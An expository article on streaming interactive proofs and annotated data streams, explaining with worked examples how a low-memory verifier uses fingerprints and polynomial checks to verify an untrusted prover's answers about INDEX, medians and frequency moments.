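# Streaming interactive proofs and annotated data streams: how a verifier with little memory checks claims about data it has read once

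## A verifier that reads the data once and a prover it does not trust

Annotated data streams and streaming interactive proofs are two models from theoretical computer science of how a verifier with very little memory can check a claim about a very large body of data. The verifier reads the data once, in the order it arrives, and keeps only a short summary. A prover, which has stored all the data, later states an answer and argues for it, and the verifier uses its summary to decide whether to accept. Researchers study how short the summary and the argument can be while still ensuring that the verifier rejects a false answer almost every time, whatever the prover does.

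A retailer might send a record of every sale to a cloud company and keep no copy. Years later, it asks the company how many pairs of blue jeans it has ever sold. Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues use this question as their example in *Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur-Merlin Communication*. The retailer has no records to check the company's answer against, and downloading the whole sales history for each question would defeat the purpose of storing it elsewhere.

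The number could be wrong even if nobody intended to cheat. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Thaler, 2013) lists dropped transactions, buggy software and hardware faults as possible causes, along with deliberate deception and break-ins by outsiders. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) adds a commercial motive: a company that charges for computation saves money if it processes only a sample of the data. The theory treats every departure from the correct procedure as the work of the cleverest possible cheat, so a protocol that is secure against that cheat also protects against accidental errors such as hardware faults.

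The retailer's one advantage is that it sees every record once, during the upload, and can compute a small summary of the data as it does so.

### The stream, the two parties and the guarantee

A *data stream* is a long sequence of items that an algorithm reads once, in order. The stream has length $m$, and the possible items are numbered from 1 to $n$; for the retailer, an item is a product code. The *frequency vector* $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$ records how often each possible item occurred. With four products, the stream 3, 1, 3, 4, 3 has the frequency vector (1, 0, 3, 1). In a more general version, each record also carries a quantity, so a sale of five pairs adds 5 to the product's entry and a return of one pair subtracts 1. The vector can be far too long to store even when the stream is of modest length. If the items are IPv6 internet addresses, for example, $n$ is $2^{128}$, as Cormode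 and colleagues point out.

The *verifier* is the party with little memory, here the retailer. The *prover* is the powerful, untrusted party that sees the same stream, here the cloud company. (Some papers call the prover the helper, or Merlin, in which case the verifier is usually Arthur.) The verifier may toss coins in private, and it ends by outputting either a value or the rejection symbol $\perp$, which means that the prover has not convinced it. Thaler (2015), in *Stream Verification*, a survey of the field, states the two conditions that a protocol for a function $F$ must meet:

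- *Completeness*: there is a prover strategy with which, on every stream, the verifier outputs the true value of $F$ with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: on every stream and against every prover strategy, the verifier outputs a false value with probability at most 1/3.

Both conditions are needed, because a verifier that always rejects is perfectly sound and one that always accepts is perfectly complete. The probabilities are taken only over the verifier's coin tosses, so both conditions must hold for every possible data stream. Soundness does not guarantee the retailer an answer. A hostile company can always force a rejection by sending gibberish, but it has only a small probability of getting a wrong number accepted.

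The error bound of 1/3 is a convention, and repetition can reduce it. If an honest prover always succeeds, as in the protocols of Cormode and colleagues, the two parties can run twenty copies in parallel with independent randomness, and the verifier rejects if any copy rejects. A false answer is then accepted with probability at most $3^{-20}$, about one in 3.5 billion. Most protocols reach such odds more efficiently by computing with larger numbers.

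The original definition, in Chakrabarti, Cormode and McGregor's *Annotations in Data Streams* (2009), required the verifier to reject, with high probability, any message other than the prescribed one. The full version (Chakrabarti et al., 2012), which added Thaler as a fourth author, requires the verifier to reject only wrong answers, so a prover who sends a different message may still have a right answer accepted.

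Thaler's survey counts five costs: the verifier's space, the total communication, the verifier's running time, the prover's running time and the number of messages. When the verifier never replies to the prover, two of these matter most. The prover's text is then called the *annotation*. Its length in bits is the *help cost* $h$, and the verifier's working memory is the *space cost* $v$. An *(h,v)-scheme* is a protocol with help cost $h$ and space cost $v$, up to constant factors. (Cormode and colleagues write their pairs the other way round, space first.) *Rounded Potentials Certify Exact Maximum Flow* (2026), which applies the model to network flows, states explicitly that the space cost includes the memory the verifier uses while reading the proof. A verifier with a small $v$ therefore cannot store a long annotation and has to check it as it arrives.

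### What the verifier cannot do alone

Some basic questions about the data cannot be answered from a small summary alone, so the retailer needs a prover to help answer them.

The clearest example is the INDEX problem, in which an algorithm reads a list of $N$ bits once, is then given a position $q$, and must report the bit at that position. An algorithm that never errs needs at least $N$ bits of memory, because its memory has to encode the whole list. With fewer than $N$ bits, the memory has fewer than $2^N$ possible states, so two of the $2^N$ possible lists leave it in the same state. If $q$ is a position where those two lists differ, the algorithm gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them.

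Letting the algorithm toss coins does not avoid this. If its summary lets it recover each bit of a random list with probability 2/3, the summary must hold at least about 0.08 bits of information per entry, which is one bit minus the uncertainty left in a guess that is right two times in three. The memory therefore still grows in proportion to $N$, and a list of a million bits needs at least about 80,000 bits of memory. The difficulty arises only because the question comes after the data. If the algorithm knew the position in advance, it could wait for that entry and store a single bit. Cormode and colleagues argue that late questions are the normal case in practice, because people form them in response to things they learn after the data has arrived.

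The blue-jeans question is INDEX with counts in place of bits, so the same bound applies. The bound also extends to problems that INDEX can be translated into, such as finding the exact median. Chakrabarti and colleagues turn the $j$th bit $x_j$ of a list of length $m$ into the number $2j - x_j$. To ask about position $i$, they append $i$ copies of the number $2m$ and $m - i$ copies of the number 1. The median is then $2i - x_i$, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0. For example, the list 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 4, 5, 7, and a question about position 3 appends 8, 8, 8 and 1. The sorted stream is 1, 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 8, 8. Its lower median is 5, which is odd, so the third bit is 1. A low-memory algorithm for exact medians would therefore give a low-memory algorithm for INDEX, which cannot exist.

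*Frequency moments* are the other standard family. The $k$th moment is $F_k = \sum_i f_i^k$, the sum of the $k$th powers of the counts. $F_1$ is the length of the stream, which one counter can find. $F_2$, which database engineers call the self-join size, is already hard to compute exactly. Suppose a stream contains one copy of each position where a bit list has a 1, and a counter records the number $w$ of these positions. Then $F_2 = w$, since every count is 0 or 1. Appending one copy of position $q$ raises $F_2$ to $w + 1$ if the bit at $q$ was 0, because a count goes from 0 to 1, and to $w + 3$ if the bit was 1, because a count goes from 1 to 2. The exact value of $F_2$ therefore reveals the bit, so computing it takes memory linear in $n$. The same argument works for every higher moment and for the number of distinct items, which stays at $w$ or rises to $w+1$.

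Streaming algorithms with little memory can approximate the answers to some of these problems well, such as $F_2$, but no comparable approximation exists for INDEX, whose answer is a single bit. With a prover's help, the verifier can get exact answers to all of them. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that a single message of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ bits lets a verifier with roughly $\sqrt{n}$ bits of memory determine single counts, medians and frequency moments. If the prover and verifier can exchange several messages, Cormode and colleagues reduce both communication and memory to the order of $\log n$ machine words for the problems they treat.

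### Why a random point exposes a false polynomial

Nearly all these protocols depend on one piece of algebra, which concerns arithmetic modulo a prime $p$. This arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to $p - 1$ and replaces every sum or product with its remainder on division by $p$. Modulo 101, for instance, 60 + 70 is 29. Each number takes at most about $\log_2 p$ bits to store, however long the computation runs, and the verifier can pick one uniformly at random because there are finitely many.

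The fact is that two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. Subtract one from the other: the difference is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ that is not zero everywhere in its coefficients, and such a polynomial has at most $d$ roots. (This is where $p$ has to be prime. Modulo 8 the polynomial $x^2 - 1$ has four roots, namely 1, 3, 5 and 7.) So if a prover sends a false polynomial in place of the true one, and the verifier compares the two at a random point that the prover could not foresee, the lie gets through with probability at most $d/p$. An example modulo 101:

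Suppose the true polynomial is $x^2 + 1$ and the prover sends the false polynomial $3x - 1$, with arithmetic modulo 101. Their difference is $(x-1)(x-2)$, so they agree only at 1 and 2. If the verifier picks the random point 10, the true value is 0 and the false one is 29, so it detects the false claim. It would have missed it at only 2 of the 101 possible points.

A larger prime makes a miss less likely. With $p = 2^{61} - 1$, whose remainders fit in a single machine word, and polynomials of degree one million, the chance of a miss is below one in two trillion. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma gives a similar bound for polynomials in several variables. If the verifier draws each coordinate at random from a set $S$, two different polynomials of total degree at most $d$ agree at that point with probability at most $d/|S|$.

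The verifier has not kept the data, but it can compute the true value it needs at its random point item by item. Chakrabarti and colleagues use a *fingerprint*, a short random summary of a long list. The verifier picks a secret random $r$ before the stream begins, starts with the number 1, and multiplies by $(r - a)$ modulo $p$ whenever an item $a$ arrives. At the end it holds the value at $r$ of a polynomial determined by the frequency vector. With $p = 101$ and $r = 10$, the stream 2, 3, 3 gives $8 \cdot 7 \cdot 7 = 392$, which leaves remainder 89. If the prover claims that the stream was 2, 2, 3, the verifier computes $8 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 = 448$, finds remainder 44, and rejects. For streams of length up to $m$ and a prime $p$ larger than every item number, two different frequency vectors have the same fingerprint with probability at most $m/p$.

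This argument works only if the prover does not know $r$. A prover who knew that $r = 10$ could claim the items 9, 20 and 29, because $1 \cdot (-10) \cdot (-19) = 190$ also leaves remainder 89. Random choices that the prover has not seen when it answers are called *private coins*, and protocols differ largely in when the verifier has to reveal them.

### Four models

The models differ in who may send messages and in how powerful a cheating prover the verifier must withstand. Chakrabarti, Cormode and McGregor started with a model in which the prover sends a single message. Cormode, Thaler and Yi let the prover and verifier exchange messages after the stream ends. Gur and Raz (2013), in *Arthur-Merlin Streaming Complexity*, let the verifier send one message, consisting only of coin tosses, before the prover replies. Chung, Kalai, Liu and Raz introduced *streaming delegation*, which Thaler's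 survey describes as a streaming interactive proof that is sound only against provers with realistic computing power.

| Model | Introduced by | Messages | Soundness holds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated data streams | Chakrabarti and colleagues | From prover to verifier only | Any prover |
| Streaming interactive proofs | Cormode and colleagues | Several, in both directions | Any prover |
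| Arthur-Merlin streaming | Gur and Raz | Coin tosses from the verifier, then a reply | Any prover |
| Streaming delegation | Chung, Kalai, Liu and Raz | In both directions | Provers limited to polynomial time |

Annotation is *online* if it depends only on data that has already arrived, and *prescient* if it may also depend on data still to come. Prescient annotation can make a hard problem trivial. For the median, the prover announces the answer before the stream starts, and the verifier checks it with two counters, one for items below it and one for items above. A cloud company cannot know next year's sales, so the retailer's case needs online annotation, and most of the research is about that kind.

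The definition of an annotated data stream allows the prover to insert annotations throughout the data, but in practice the annotation nearly always comes at the end. In *Streaming Graph Computations with a Helpful Advisor*, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2010) argue that this spares the prover and verifier from synchronising and suits a customer who uploads data first and asks questions about it later. They also knew of no non-trivial problem for which annotations during the stream achieve more than a single message at the end. *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams* (2014) adds that the prover can send the whole proof as a single email attachment.

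### Where the models came from

Database researchers had met the practical problem some years earlier, and Chakrabarti and colleagues describe several of their methods. Tucker and others studied "punctuations", markers in a stream that indicate, for example, that no more records for a certain time will follow. These amount to simple prescient annotations. Yi and others used an annotation as long as the data to check that a claimed grouping of records matches the input. Li and others answered questions about a sliding window of recent records, but the security of their method rests on the assumption that the prover cannot find two inputs to a cryptographic hash function that give the same output. The annotated-stream model needs no such assumption. Later papers are not quite consistent about how much memory these systems need. Chakrabarti and colleagues credit the sliding-window method of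 Li and others with logarithmic space, whereas Cormode and colleagues describe sliding-window work by Li and others as needing space proportional to the window.

Interactive proofs go back to 1985, and protocols for verifiers with little memory soon followed. Chakrabarti and colleagues observe that many of these protocols require the verifier to store its input, so they are of little use for streams. An exception is Lipton's *Efficient checking of computations* (1990), which showed that a verifier with logarithmic memory can check a computation even if it sees its record only once.

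Gertner, Kannan and Viswanathan came closest to the later models in an unpublished 2002 manuscript. They proved that a verifier with logarithmic memory, given an annotation whose length may be any polynomial in the length of the input, can handle exactly the problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. NP includes many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so having so little memory does not seem to limit what the verifier can check.

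The drawback is that the annotation can be very long. If its length may be polynomial in the size of the input, the prover can repeat the entire input as often as the check requires, and the verifier can use fingerprints to confirm that each copy matches the original. Reading the data only once is then no longer a restriction. The difference between online and prescient annotation also disappears, because the prover can replay everything after the stream has ended. The retailer would receive its full sales history back, perhaps many times, with the answer to every question.

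The theorem leaves open what happens when the proof must be shorter than the data. A verifier that stores the whole frequency vector needs no proof, and a verifier that stores one fingerprint can check the whole vector when the prover sends it back. In 2009, Chakrabarti, Cormode and McGregor looked for schemes between these two extremes, with the annotation and the memory both sublinear in the size of the data.

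## Checking a single item, and the tradeoff between annotation and memory

The verifier can cut the frequency vector into blocks and keep one fingerprint for each block. This takes less memory than storing the whole vector and less annotation than having the prover replay all of it. Chakrabarti and colleagues use this idea to check a single entry of a list, and prove that no scheme with online annotation can do much better.

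### One fingerprint for each block

For a vector $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$ of counts, a prime $q$ larger than $n$ and a random number $r$ between 0 and $q-1$, the fingerprint is

$$\mathrm{BF}_q(r, f) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} (r - j)^{f_j} \bmod q.$$

The verifier computes this product one item at a time, as before. If two different vectors each have counts that add up to at most $m$, their products are equal for at most $m$ of the $q$ possible values of $r$. Yi, Li and colleagues discuss constructions of this type for database queries in *Small Synopses for Group-By Query Verification on Outsourced Data Streams*.

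A list of bits fits the definition if its items are the positions of its 1s. The block 101, for example, has the fingerprint $(r-1)(r-3)$. The scheme for INDEX on a list of $N$ bits works for any $h$ and $v$ with $hv \geq N$:

1. Before the list arrives, the verifier picks a prime $q$ between $3h$ and $6h$ and a secret random $r$.
2. The verifier treats the list as $v$ blocks of $h$ bits and keeps a separate fingerprint for each, numbering the positions from 1 again in every block. When a 1 arrives at position $j$ of a block, the verifier multiplies that block's fingerprint by $r - j$.
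3. After the list has ended, both parties learn which position $i$ the question is about. The prover replays the block that contains it.
4. The verifier computes the fingerprint of the replay as it comes in, and sets aside the one bit it needs. If the result equals the stored fingerprint of that block, it outputs the bit. Otherwise it rejects.

Take the twelve bits 101 001 110 010 as four blocks of three, with $q = 11$ and $r = 5$. The fingerprint of 101 is $(5-1)(5-3) = 8$, that of 001 is $5 - 3 = 2$, that of 110 is $4 \cdot 3 = 12$, which leaves remainder 1, and that of 010 is $5 - 2 = 3$. The verifier stores 8, 2, 1 and 3 and discards the bits. Suppose it is then asked for bit 8, the middle bit of the third block. An honest prover replays 110, whose fingerprint matches the stored 1, and the verifier outputs the middle bit, which is 1. If the prover sends 100 instead, to claim the bit is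 0, the verifier computes the fingerprint $5 - 1 = 4$ and rejects.

The replay 100 would have passed only if $(r-1)(r-2)$ and $r-1$ had left the same remainder, which happens for $r = 1$ and $r = 3$. A cheating prover could also send one of the three other replays with a 0 in the middle. The replay 101 passes only for $r = 1$, and 001 never passes. The replay 000 has no 1s to multiply, so its fingerprint is 1. It passes for $r = 5$ and $r = 9$, and so would have passed in this example. But the prover has to choose a replay without knowing $r$, and none of these four passes for more than 2 of the 11 values. The general bound on the error is $h/q$, here 3/11, and choosing $q$ above $3h$ always keeps it below 1/3.

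The verifier has to keep all $v$ fingerprints because it learns the position only after reading the list. If it kept fingerprints for only half of the blocks, it could not check a replay of the others, so for half of all questions it would have to reject or accept the prover's answer unchecked. It also cannot merge the fingerprints into one, because checking a fingerprint of the whole list requires a replay of the whole list.

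For a list of a million bits, the smallest suitable primes give these costs:

| Blocks | Annotation (bits) | Memory for $r$ and the fingerprints (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 44 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,515 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 12,012 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90,009 |

If the annotation is ten times shorter, the verifier needs somewhat less than ten times as much memory, because shorter blocks allow a smaller prime. The combined size of the annotation and memory is smallest when both are near the square root of $N$, to within a logarithmic factor.

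The blue jeans retailer needs counts rather than bits, and the scheme works almost unchanged. The prover replays $h$ counts, and the prime must be at least three times the total number of sales. Suppose the retailer sells a million different products, makes ten billion sales in all and keeps one fingerprint for every 10,000 products, with the prime $2^{61} - 1$. Its summary takes 101 machine words, about 800 bytes. To answer a question about one product, the company sends the counts of the 10,000 products in that product's block, which take 50 kilobytes at five bytes each. The retailer rejects any replay whose counts add up to more than ten billion. With this check, the probability that it accepts a false replay is below one in 200 million. Each sale requires one multiplication by the retailer.

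A slightly different check removes the logarithmic factor from the memory. In *QMA/qpoly ⊆ PSPACE/poly*, Aaronson used a summary with only one bit for each block. An error-correcting code turns each block into a codeword only a constant factor longer, so that the codewords of two different blocks differ in a constant fraction of their positions. The summary consists of one secret random position and the bit at that position in each block's codeword. A false replay has a different codeword, so its bit at the secret position is wrong with constant probability, and a few repetitions raise that probability as close to 1 as needed. For $hv \geq N$, the summary takes $v + \log N$ bits, up to constant factors. Aaronson also proved that a summary of order $\log N$ bits is necessary however long the annotation is.

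### Why the product cannot be much smaller

The lower bound for annotated INDEX starts from the lower bound without a prover, which theorists usually express as a problem for two people. Alice holds the list, Bob holds the position, and Bob has to name the bit at that position after receiving one message from Alice. They can use any streaming algorithm for INDEX to do this, with Alice running it on her list and sending Bob the contents of its memory. The *one-way randomized communication complexity* of a problem is the length of the shortest message with which Alice and Bob, both tossing coins, succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every input. If Bob could speak first, INDEX would take only about $\log_2 N$ bits, since he could tell Alice the position. He can't, because Alice stands for the verifier before anyone has asked the question.

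The linear bound on the verifier's memory also holds for Alice's message. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) proves this by counting. In a deterministic protocol, a message of $N/10$ bits leaves Bob with at most $2^{N/10}$ possible lists of answers. When $N$ is large, at least half of all lists of $N$ bits differ from every one of these answer lists in at least a quarter of the places. Randomness does not help Bob, because a randomized protocol is a random choice among deterministic ones.

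*Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) uses this bound to prove lower bounds on the memory that a one-pass algorithm needs for constraint satisfaction problems. It credits the bound to Ablayev and to Kremer, Nisan and Ron.

To bring in the prover, suppose that some online scheme solves INDEX with $h$ bits of annotation, $v$ bits of memory and an error of at most 1/3. Alice and Bob can turn it into a protocol that needs no prover. (The scheme may include annotation that arrives with the list, but this depends only on the list, so Alice can write it herself.)

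Alice runs roughly $12h$ copies of the verifier on her list, using fresh random bits for each, and sends Bob the memory of every copy. For each of the $2^h$ annotations a prover could send, Bob finishes running every copy with that annotation and checks whether more than half of them output 1. He answers 1 if this happens for at least one annotation, and 0 otherwise.

If the true bit is 1, the honest annotation is among those that Bob tries. Each copy fails on it with probability at most 1/3, so a majority of the copies almost always output 1. If the true bit is 0, soundness guarantees that a copy outputs 1 on any particular annotation with probability at most 1/3. With $12h$ copies, the probability that a majority output 1 on that annotation is below $2^{-h}/3$, by a standard estimate. There are $2^h$ annotations, so the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most 1/3.

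Bob's search takes exponential time, but the bound on INDEX restricts only the length of Alice's message. That message has about $12hv$ bits, so $12hv$ must be at least of order $N$, and hence

$$h \cdot v = \Omega(N).$$

$\Omega(N)$ means "at least a constant times $N$". The bound implies that the sum of the annotation length and the memory is at least of order $\sqrt{N}$. It describes how the product of the two grows with $N$, but its constant is small. For a list of a million bits, the lower bound on the product is only about 7,000, whereas the scheme with 1,000 blocks has a product of about 12 million.

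Aaronson had used the same trick of trying every possible message, and he illustrated it with a story about a graduate student, Bob. Bob's adviser, Alice, is wise and honest but too busy to find out what her students are working on, so she gives them all the same short advice. Merlin knows the answer to Bob's problem but may mislead him. Bob would like to check Merlin's specific claims against Alice's vague advice, but the bound shows that at least one of them must send a very long message. Aaronson's main theorem extends the bound to quantum messages, weakening it by only a factor of order $\log^2 N$. The quantum proof is harder because Bob disturbs Alice's message each time he tests it, whereas he can reuse an ordinary message for all $2^h$ trials.

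Apart from the last step, nothing in the argument depends on INDEX. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore state it for any function $F$ of Alice's and Bob's inputs. If $R^{\to}(F)$ is the one-way randomized communication complexity of $F$, every online scheme satisfies

$$h \cdot v = \Omega\bigl(R^{\to}(F)\bigr).$$

A prover who sends only annotation can therefore reduce the total bits of annotation and memory to about the square root of the memory the verifier would need alone, but no further. If the verifier can also send messages to the prover, INDEX needs only logarithmically many bits in total.

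This method can't prove a lower bound above order $\sqrt{n}$ on the total of annotation and memory, because Alice can always send her whole input, so $R^{\to}(F)$ is at most the input length $n$. Counting arguments show that some functions require more than that in every online scheme, but Thaler lists naming one as an open problem.

### The median, announced before or after the data

The lower bound assumes that the prover cannot act on the question before the verifier has read the list. Otherwise INDEX is trivial, because the prover can announce the position at the start, and the verifier can store the bit there and check at the end that the position matches the question. The proof fails for such prescient schemes because the verifier's memory may depend on an annotation that came before the list. Alice would have to prepare a separate set of memories for each of the $2^h$ possible annotations,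 which would make her message exponentially long.

The same gap appears for the median, a problem of practical interest. Chakrabarti and colleagues treat it as a case of SELECTION, which asks for the item of a given rank $\rho$ in a stream of $m$ numbers. An item $s$ is a correct answer if fewer than $\rho$ items are smaller than $s$ and at most $m - \rho$ items are larger. With prescient annotation, the verifier can check this with two counters. For the stream 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 8, 8, 1 and the rank 4, the prover claims 5 at the start, and the verifier counts three smaller items and four larger ones and accepts. If the prover had claimed 4, the verifier would have counted five larger items, one more than allowed. The check uses no randomness and never errs. For a billion numbers, it takes two 30-bit counters, plus the memory for the claimed value.

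An online prover names $s$ only when the stream is over, and by then it is too late to start counting. The verifier would have needed a counter for every value that might turn out to be the median. The online scheme gives it the next best thing, which is a fingerprinted record of all those counters. Let $b_k$ be the number of items smaller than $k$. Whenever an item $a$ arrives, each of the entries $b_{a+1}, \dots, b_n$ goes up by 1. The verifier does not store these entries. It cuts the vector $b$ into $v$ blocks of length $h$ and updates one fingerprint for each block, as in the INDEX scheme. When the stream has ended, the prover names $s$ and replays the block that contains $b_s$ and $b_{s+1}$, or two blocks if the entries fall on either side of a cut. The verifier checks the replay against its fingerprints and then tests whether

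$$b_s < \rho \leq b_{s+1}.$$

In the example, $b$ is (0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5). With blocks of length four, the prover claims that the median is 5 and replays 3, 4, 4, 5. The verifier reads $b_5 = 3$ and $b_6 = 4$, and accepts because $3 < 4 \leq 4$. To get 7 accepted as the median, the prover would have to lower $b_7$ from 4 to 3 or less, and the altered block would almost certainly have the wrong fingerprint if the prime is large. The prime must be larger here than for plain counts because one item can raise nearly $n$ entries, so the entries of $b$ can add up to almost $mn$. Each fingerprint still takes at most a constant times $\log m$ bits if $n$ is at most a fixed power of $m$.

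The annotation takes about $h \log m$ bits and the memory about $v \log m$ bits, for any $h$ and $v$ with $hv \geq n$. Nothing the verifier stores depends on $\rho$, so it can choose $\rho$ at the end of the stream. For instance, someone who has recorded response times can decide afterwards to ask for the 99th percentile.

No online scheme can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because INDEX can be translated into a median problem. The translation turns each bit $x_j$ into the number $2j - x_j$ and the later question into a run of very large and very small numbers. Alice and Bob can each produce their part of the stream one item at a time, without annotation or extra memory. An online scheme for the median would therefore solve INDEX with the same amount of annotation and memory, so $hv = \Omega(m)$. Prescience exponentially reduces the total annotation and memory needed for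 the median, from about the square root of the stream length to logarithmic in that length.

Other problems gain much less from a prover that knows the whole stream in advance. For totals such as $F_2$, the product of annotation and memory must still be of order $n$. *New Verification Schemes for Frequency-Based Functions on Data Streams* (2020) describes two earlier schemes for a wide class of such problems, which includes counting distinct items. The online scheme needs about $n^{2/3} \log^{4/3} n$ bits each of annotation and memory, and the prescient one needs about $n^{2/3} \log n$, so knowing the stream in advance reduces each by a factor of only about $\log^{1/3} n$.

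### When a prover can know the data first

*Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams* criticizes prescient schemes because the prover may have to "see into the future", and *Streaming Verification for Graph Problems* (2020) calls online schemes arguably the best-motivated of the models. This is plainly right for a stream of events that are still happening, such as sales or network traffic. But a stream can also be an old data set that the verifier reads from beginning to end, and then the prover may already have seen all of it.

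Das, Paz and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Graph Property Certification*, build a model on this second case. A user asks a cloud service to run a demanding computation on a huge input. The service returns the result with a short certificate, which the user keeps at hand while reading the input as a stream. The paper's simplest example is the claim that three colours are enough to colour a network's nodes so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour. The certificate gives each node's colour in two bits, and as each link arrives, the verifier checks that its two ends have different colours. If no such colouring exists, every certificate fails at some link, whatever order the links arrive in. Without a certificate, the memory needed to decide the question grows with the square of the number of nodes.

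The verifier in this model uses no randomness and never errs, which online schemes cannot usually offer. An online verifier has to summarise the data before it knows the proof, so it compresses them at a secret random point. A verifier that already has the certificate can test each item directly. *Rounded Potentials Certify Exact Maximum Flow* gives both versions for maximum flow, the largest amount that a network of $n$ nodes can carry between two given points. Both use annotation and memory of order $n$, up to logarithmic factors, so receiving the certificate first saves hardly any memory. It does make the check deterministic, whereas a verifier that receives the certificate last needs private coins and accepts a small probability of error.

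The retailer does not fit the certificate-first model because it reads its sales as they happen. Replaying the full history after the company has stated its answer would bring back the burden the retailer wanted to avoid. Prescience adds little burden only if the verifier was going to read all the data after the prover anyway, as when both download a public archive from a third party.

Scheme designers can sometimes turn a prescient scheme into an online one. Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2013), in *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams*, did this for streams that contain only a few of a vast number of possible items. In their simpler scheme, the prover looks at the whole stream in advance and announces a rule that renames the items with much smaller numbers, giving each distinct item in the stream a different number. An online prover cannot know which rule will work, so it begins with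 a random guess and amends the rule once the stream has ended. The hard part is keeping the amendments consistent with the data, since the verifier has already processed every item under the original guess and cannot reread the stream.

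## Checking totals over the whole stream in one message

The block fingerprints of the INDEX scheme work for a single count because the prover replays only the block that contains it. A total such as $F_2$, the sum of the squares of all the counts, depends on every block, so the prover would have to replay the whole frequency vector. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoid this by replacing the fingerprints with numbers that the verifier can combine across blocks. The prover then sends one polynomial that covers all the blocks. Chakrabarti and colleagues adapted the idea from a protocol of Aaronson and Wigderson and trace it to the interactive proofs of Lund and others in the early 1990s.

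### One polynomial for a grid of counts

The scheme arranges the $n$ counts in a grid with $h$ rows and $v$ columns, where $hv \geq n$. Suppose twelve products have the counts in the first three rows of this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 63 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 170 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
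| Extension to $x = 4$ | 6 | −14 | −11 | −25 | 978 |

The correct answer is $F_2 = 63 + 170 + 3 = 236$. The last row contains the four numbers that the verifier stores.

Exactly one polynomial of degree at most $h - 1$ passes through the $h$ counts of a column. For the first column it is $2x^2 - 9x + 10$, which takes the values 3, 0 and 1 at $x = 1, 2, 3$. Theorists call such a polynomial a *low-degree extension* of the data because it matches the data at the original positions and also has values everywhere else, such as 6 at $x = 4$.

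Before the stream begins, the verifier picks a secret random $r$ modulo a prime $q$, which must exceed the largest possible total. As the stream goes by, the verifier keeps track of the value of each column's polynomial at $r$, for a total of $v$ numbers. The example stream has 38 items, so $F_2$ is at most $38^2 = 1444$. The example uses the next prime, $q = 1447$, and $r = 4$. (Modulo 1447, −14 equals 1433.)

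The verifier can keep these values up to date without storing any counts. If a column contains the counts $a$, $b$ and $c$, the value of its polynomial at 4 is $a - 3b + 3c$. The verifier therefore starts every column at 0. For each sale of a product in row 1, it adds 1 to the number for that product's column. For a product in row 2 it subtracts 3, and for one in row 3 it adds 3. The other columns' numbers stay the same, because a sale changes only the polynomial of its own column. Column 4 had two sales in row 1 and nine in row 2, which gives $2 - 27 = -25$. For general $h$ and $r$, a sale in row $a$ adds

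$$\prod_{i \neq a} \frac{r - i}{a - i} \bmod q,$$

where $i$ runs over the other rows and division means multiplication by the inverse modulo $q$. A return subtracts the same amount.

Now write $f(X, y)$ for the polynomial of column $y$. When the stream has ended, the prover sends a polynomial that it claims is

$$s(X) = \sum_{y=1}^{v} f(X, y)^k .$$

At $X = 1$ this is the sum of the $k$th powers of the counts in row 1, at $X = 2$ it is the same sum for row 2, and so on. The frequency moment $F_k$ is therefore $s(1) + \dots + s(h)$. Since each column's polynomial has degree at most $h - 1$, the degree of $s$ is at most $k(h-1)$, however many columns there are. In the example with $k = 2$, an honest prover sends the five coefficients of

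$$s(X) = 100X^4 - 764X^3 + 1947X^2 - 1886X + 666 .$$

The verifier can compute the true value of $s$ at one point, $r$, because it has every column's value there. It adds the squares of its four stored numbers and gets $36 + 196 + 121 + 625 = 978$. Then it evaluates the prover's polynomial at 4. If the result is 978, it adds the polynomial's values at 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 236. Otherwise it rejects.

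Suppose a cheating prover wants the verifier to accept 490. It could subtract $2(X-5)(X-6)(X-7)(X-8)$ from the true polynomial. This lowers the sum of the values at 1, 2 and 3 by 2640, and $236 - 2640$ equals 490 modulo 1447. But the false polynomial agrees with the true one only at 5, 6, 7 and 8. At 4 the false polynomial's value is 930, so the verifier rejects. Two different polynomials of degree at most 4 agree at no more than 4 points, so any false polynomial passes with probability at most 4/1447, or about one in 360. The general bound is $k(h-1)/q$.

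The annotation contains $k(h-1) + 1$ numbers, and the verifier stores $v + 1$. Each number takes about $k \log m$ bits, because $q$ must exceed $m^k$, so this is a $(k^2 h \log m, kv \log m)$-scheme. For the retailer with a million products and ten billion sales, a 1,000 by 1,000 grid and the prime $2^{127} - 1$ are enough. The verifier stores 16 kilobytes, the prover sends 32 kilobytes, and a false value of $F_2$ passes with probability below $10^{-34}$.

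The honest prover has more work to do because it must extend every column to about $h$ further points. On a square grid, this takes on the order of $n^{3/2}$ steps if the prover computes each value separately. In *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, Thaler and his co-authors use a fast Fourier transform to compute all of a column's new values at once, which reduces the prover's work to order $n \log n$.

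### Comparing two lists

The scheme for $F_2$ also gives the inner product of two lists $a$ and $b$, which is the sum of the products $a_i b_i$, because

$$a \cdot b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(F_2(a + b) - F_2(a) - F_2(b)\bigr).$$

For the bit lists 1011 and 0111, the sum is (1, 1, 2, 2), so the formula gives an inner product of $(10 - 3 - 3)/2 = 2$, which is correct because both lists have a 1 in two positions. The *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two bit lists differ, is the total number of 1s in both lists minus twice the inner product, here $6 - 4 = 2$.

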